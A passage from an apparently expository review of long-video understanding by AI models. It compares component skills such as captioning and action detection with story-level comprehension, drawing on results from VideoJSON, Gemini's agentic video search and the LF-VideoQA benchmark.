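The Object Transformer had the best average rank. But on the relationship task, which is the closest to following a story, it beat VideoBERT by only 0.3 points and the short-clip model by 0.7. The standard error of its score was 1.4 points, so both leads may be due to chance. The short-clip model was clearly the best at predicting release year, which Wu and Krähenbühl say is often recognisable from picture quality alone.

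The near tie on relationships might mean that clip skills carry over to longer videos, or that the task doesn't require much of the video. Strafforello, Schutte and van Gemert (2023), in *Are current long-term video understanding datasets long-term?*, checked the second explanation by showing some people full videos and others a single short segment. For each video, they took the answer from the segment on which viewers agreed most. People identified the relationship correctly in eight of nine videos, whether they saw the full video or a segment.

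Nine videos are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that many of the relationships can be recognised from a single moment. If so, the models' scores of about 53% depended little on connecting distant scenes. The models were probably bad at recognising what a marriage or a friendship looks like, even though SlowFast had learned hundreds of actions.

Wu and Krähenbühl also kept the detector's output the same and changed only how the model combined it. Averaging the output over the video scored 37.5% on relationships, while a network that related the people to one another scored 54.7%. These were single runs, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but 17 points is large for models that start from the same detections.

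Three models are too few to show how well component scores predict story scores in general. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models on language benchmarks.

### Errors that multiply and errors that cancel

A model can have accurate components and still misunderstand a plot because small errors accumulate. To understand a betrayal, a viewer may need to know who made a promise, who heard it, who broke it and who found out. Suppose a plot depends on 20 linked identifications like these, a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

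0.95²⁰ = 0.36

A system that scored 95% on a component test of individual plot links would get at least one link wrong in 64% of plots with 20 links, assuming its errors were independent. The pipelines that teams built for NIST's film graphs were exposed to this problem because each step relied on the one before.

The calculation is too pessimistic for facts that a film repeats, such as who its main character is. Suppose the system gets three independent chances at each identification and goes with the majority. It is then right if at least two of the three are right:

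0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

For 20 identifications, the chance of getting them all right rises to

0.99275²⁰ = 0.86

Repetition doesn't help if the errors have a common cause. A system that confuses two bearded men will probably confuse them every time they appear, so a majority vote will give the same wrong answer. Repetition also can't help with something that happens once, and the turning points of a story are often the facts that are repeated least. *Deadpool & Wolverine* shows Wade and Logan together many times, but Wade admits his doubts about the TVA only once.

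Context can also help correct errors. When Wu and Krähenbühl added the Object Transformer, which uses the surrounding video, to an ordinary action detector, the detector's mean average precision on AVA rose from 29.4% to 31.0%. The Object Transformer alone reached 29.3% even when they hid the visual features of the person whose action it had to classify. It could often infer the action from what came before and after, and from what other people were doing. Component skills can therefore benefit from an understanding of more of the video, as well as contribute to it.

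### Answering from one text record per minute

If a system's components are reliable enough, a language model may be able to combine their outputs to understand the whole video. In LLoVi, a 2024 system by Ce Zhang and colleagues, one model describes short clips and a language model answers questions from the descriptions. Shaar and colleagues report that LLoVi raised the best result on EgoSchema by 18 points. This gain is large, but EgoSchema's three-minute clips show everyday activities without a plot, so the result doesn't test whether captions preserve one.

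Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoJSON*, applied a similar idea to recordings that cover days or weeks. Their system works in three steps:

1. It cuts the video into one-minute pieces. A vision-language model receives one frame per second from each piece, together with a transcript of the speech.
2. The model writes one text record for each minute. The record contains a detailed caption and separate entries for events, people, objects, places, relations, speech, on-screen text and mood.
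3. When a question arrives, another model writes short programs to search the records. It reads what they return and decides what to look for next, with a limit of 30 model calls.

One example is a question about what someone usually did after dinner that week. A program can find every record that mentions dinner and note the times. A second program can then print the records that follow each meal, even though they may not mention dinner.

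The table shows results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the answering model, on 200 questions from each set. EgoLifeQA has multiple-choice questions about first-person recordings. Week, Day and Month are parts of MM-Lifelong, which requires written answers.

| What the answering model could use | EgoLifeQA | Week | Day | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, searched with programs | 79.0% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 49.5% |
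| The same, plus the video | 77.0% | 60.5% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Captions only, searched with programs | 77.5% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 45.0% |
| Records, with keyword search only | 64.5% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 43.3% |

On these questions, a model without access to the video can score about as well as one that can go back and check it. Access to the video changed the scores by between −2 and +4.25 points and more than doubled the cost per question. When Guo and colleagues repeated their main experiment, the standard deviation of the scores was as high as 2.7 points, so several of these differences may be noise.

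The questions may still require vision, because the captioning model had already processed every minute of video. The records contain speech transcripts as well as descriptions of pictures, and about half of the programs written by the answering model read the transcripts.

How the model searched affected scores much more than whether it could return to the video. When it could search the components' records only by keyword, scores fell by 6 to 15 points. The records were the same, so this is good evidence that the quality of the components doesn't determine the result.

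Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to search better without changing the records. They trained Qwen-3.5-Flash on 64 examples of successful searches through an unrelated livestream. Its score rose from 38.5% to 46.8% on Week and from 34.4% to 39.7% on Month. It also rose by about three points on Day, but that gain could be due to chance.

The system was much better at some kinds of question than others. On EgoMemReason, another set of questions about first-person recordings, it scored 86% on ordering, where the best earlier result was 44%. Every record has a time, which probably makes ordering easy for a program. On counting, it scored 32%, below the earlier best of 50%. Counting the records that mention an object can give the wrong total, because two records may mention the same object and a caption may leave it out.

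### Reading less of the video

In September 2026, Google released a new video search mode for its Gemini models, described in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026). Gemini normally processes a video at a fixed rate, one frame per second by default. In the new mode, it chooses which parts to inspect, how closely, and whether to use frames, sound or the transcript. Doshi and Lučić report that this improves accuracy "by up to 7%".

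The improvement on long videos was smaller. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) gives the figures behind the announcement, which are for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Tokens are the units of input that a model processes.

| Test | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, search | Tokens per question, fixed rate | Tokens per question, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1H-VideoQA | 87.5% | 88.5% | 397,600 | 47,700 |
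| LVBench | 85.1% | 88.6% | 300,300 | 36,000 |
| Minerva | 73.7% | 79.0% | 80,900 | 33,600 |

The 7% is the relative gain on Minerva, a test of complex reasoning. On the two long-video tests, accuracy rose by 1.0 and 3.5 points while the model used 88% fewer tokens. Google chose and ran the tests itself.

The results show that the model didn't need most of the frames, but not that it needed only an eighth of each video's content. Speech takes up far fewer tokens than pictures. Subtitles average about 14,000 tokens per film in the set that Shaar and colleagues collected, so a budget of 47,700 tokens could cover all the dialogue in a film and still leave room for frames.

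Doshi and Lučić suggest four uses: finding a split-second moment, searching hours of footage for a detail, spotting anomalies, and counting objects or repeated movements. None of these requires the model to follow a story.

### Questions about what characters believe

Shaar and colleagues built LF-VideoQA so that answering its questions requires more than finding details. It has 6,327 questions about 94 films released in 2023 or later. Each question is about what a character knows or believes, such as how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by the time they are in Wade's apartment.

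One language model divided each screenplay into scenes and went through them in order, recording what each character saw, heard, inferred and wrongly believed, and what they thought other characters believed. Another model wrote the questions from these records and checked every claim in the reference answers against the screenplay.

*Oppenheimer* shows why a character's beliefs are hard to recover from descriptions of individual scenes. Early in the film, Einstein talks privately with Oppenheimer and then walks past Lewis Strauss. Strauss comes to believe that Oppenheimer turned Einstein against him, and the film reveals what the two men said only at the end. An accurate caption of the early scene would record that Einstein walked past, but not what Strauss came to believe or that he was wrong.

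Systems answer in their own words, and a language model judges whether each answer asserts, contradicts or omits each claim on a list. A complete answer must make the core claims. It may omit context claims, which give background, but must not contradict them. Recall is the share of core claims that the answer asserts. Precision is the number of claims the answer asserts divided by the number it asserts or contradicts.

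One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* concerns how Wade's approach to Logan changes. It has two core claims: that Wade agrees to team up with Logan, and that by the party at the end he trusts Logan enough to take his advice. A context claim says that Logan realises Wade misled him. Suppose an answer covers the team and Logan's realisation but never reaches the party, and contradicts nothing:

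recall = 1/2 = 0.50

precision = 2/(2 + 0) = 1

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

Grading against a list of claims shows what an answer left out, which a single overall mark would not. But the grade depends heavily on which claims are in the list. One answer to this question described Wade moving from manipulation to respect and self-sacrifice. Many viewers would consider that a fair account of how he changes, but the answer received credit for neither core claim.

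Three language models that graded the same answers agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.78. The claims are less certain. Two people checked 494 of them, and both judged 80.4% to be factually supported.

### What each kind of input contributed

Shaar and colleagues gave the same models different versions of each film, including captions and silent video. Each caption described ten seconds, and the model that wrote the captions saw characters' names next to their faces. The table shows results for Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, along with the researchers' measure of how much hedging its answers contained.

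| What Qwen3.6 received | F1 | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.016 | 0.891 |
| Video | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Subtitles | 0.165 | 0.770 |
| Captions and subtitles | 0.244 | 0.577 |
| Video and subtitles | 0.304 | 0.118 |
| Screenplay | 0.505 | 0.343 |

Captions were almost useless alone, but they raised the score by 0.079 when the model also had subtitles. A caption that says Logan turns away from Wade means little until the reader knows what Wade has just told him. Scoring each component separately therefore can't show how much its value depends on the others.

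The near-zero score for captions may be partly due to hedging. An answer that declines the question gets no credit, and Qwen3.6 hedged far more with captions than with video. Keye-VL-1.5, a smaller model that hedged much less, scored 0.071 from captions. Hedging may also explain some of the advantage of video over captions for Qwen3.6.

Giving a model the screenplay approximates near-perfect recognition. Even then, the highest F1 was 0.544, from Qwen3.8, which stated about half of the core claims.

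The screenplay scores probably exaggerate how much better recognition would help. The questions came from the screenplays, so the screenplays were bound to contain the answers, while the finished films may show some of them less clearly. Stage directions can also state what a character realises, which a camera can only suggest. Some of the missing credit may be due to flaws in the questions and claims rather than in the models, and there is no score for people who watched the films. Shaar and colleagues also tested only open-weight models, so stronger closed models might do much better.

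### Changing one component at a time

Shaar and colleagues also measured how much one component, the captions, affected the whole task, as Vicol and colleagues had done with characters' faces. They had Qwen3.6 answer from subtitles together with captions by each of five models, including itself. Its F1 was between 0.20 and 0.24 with captions by Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5. Poor captions by Keye-VL-1.5 lowered its F1 to 0.13, from 0.16 with subtitles alone.

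Captioning skill therefore affects how well a system answers questions about a story. But good captions weren't enough, as the results for Qwen3.8 show. In the last row of this table, each model used its own captions.

| Input | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.505 | 0.544 |
| Subtitles | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Captions and subtitles | 0.244 | 0.112 |

Qwen3.8 read screenplays and subtitles better than Qwen3.6 did. Its captions were also good, since Qwen3.6 scored 0.23 with them. Yet when Qwen3.8 answered from its own captions and subtitles, it got less than half Qwen3.6's score, and less than it got from subtitles alone. Shaar and colleagues suggest that noisy or repetitive descriptions can distract a model. This is only one model, and a different prompt might have helped, but anyone who tested its captioning and reading separately would have expected a better result.

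Guo and colleagues made similar substitutions. Using a weaker captioning model lowered scores by 0.25 to 12 points on EgoLifeQA and the three parts of MM-Lifelong. Keeping the same records but replacing Qwen-3.5-Flash with DeepSeek as the answering model raised scores on the same four sets by about 12 to 30 points. The answering model can therefore change the final result a great deal, and a captioning score doesn't measure its contribution. These figures don't prove that reasoning matters more than captioning, because the two substitutions may not have changed model ability by the same amount.

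### Scattered facts and changing beliefs

VideoJSON could answer questions about a week of recordings from text, and adding the video helped little. In LF-VideoQA, the video was clearly better than captions, and even the screenplay led to incomplete answers. The results most likely differ because the two sets of questions require different information.

To answer a question about what someone usually did after dinner, a system needs scattered facts. It can tell from the question what to search for, it can check each dinner separately, and missing one of seven probably won't change the answer. None of this is true of a question about whether Logan still trusts Wade. The relevant scenes may not mention trust, so the system has to understand the story to know what to look for. If it misses the admission at minute 61, it will still take the promise at minute 35 to be sincere.

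Results from a search agent in LF-VideoQA support this explanation. The agent used Qwen3.6 and could look up passages instead of receiving the whole film at once. One version had access to the screenplay. The table compares this version's F1 on six of the eleven question types with that of Qwen3.6 reading the whole screenplay. The time span is the average distance between the earliest and latest scenes that a question depends on.

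| What the question concerns | Time span | Whole screenplay | Screenplay through search |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a character learns a fact | 5 minutes | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Whether a character accepts a claim | 4 minutes | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| What a character thinks another believes about a third | 5 minutes | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| How a character's trust in another changes | 60 minutes | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The order in which a character learns facts | 52 minutes | 0.33 | 0.18 |
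| What a character comes to know over the film | 68 minutes | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Search works better when there is a particular passage to look up. It preserved about three-quarters of the score on questions about how a character learned one fact, but about half on questions about everything a character came to know over the film.

The distance between relevant scenes is only one source of difficulty. Questions about what one character thinks another believes about a third usually depend on scenes close together, but they had the lowest score even when the whole screenplay was provided. Time spans in LF-VideoQA also average 23 minutes but vary widely. Questions about learning a fact and accepting a claim make up 41% of the set, and most of the evidence for them falls within a few minutes.

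Finding the right evidence is still part of the problem. In Movie Facts and Fibs, models judged claims more accurately when they received only the relevant frames, and in NEST they were much worse at locating events than at linking events that someone had already described. The LF-VideoQA agent scored 0.201 with its ordinary tools, which could search subtitles, find clips and list the characters in a scene, and 0.332 with the screenplay. But Qwen3.6 scored 0.505 when it read the same screenplay from beginning to end, so better evidence accounted for less than half of the gap between 0.201 and 0.505.

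The contrast with VideoJSON could have other causes. Guo and colleagues used a different answering model and richer records, which combined speech and pictures from each minute. Their first-person recordings also differ from films, in which a cut can skip a year and a character's expression can matter more than the action. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the VideoJSON system on the questions in LF-VideoQA and use the same model to answer from the records, the video and the screenplay.
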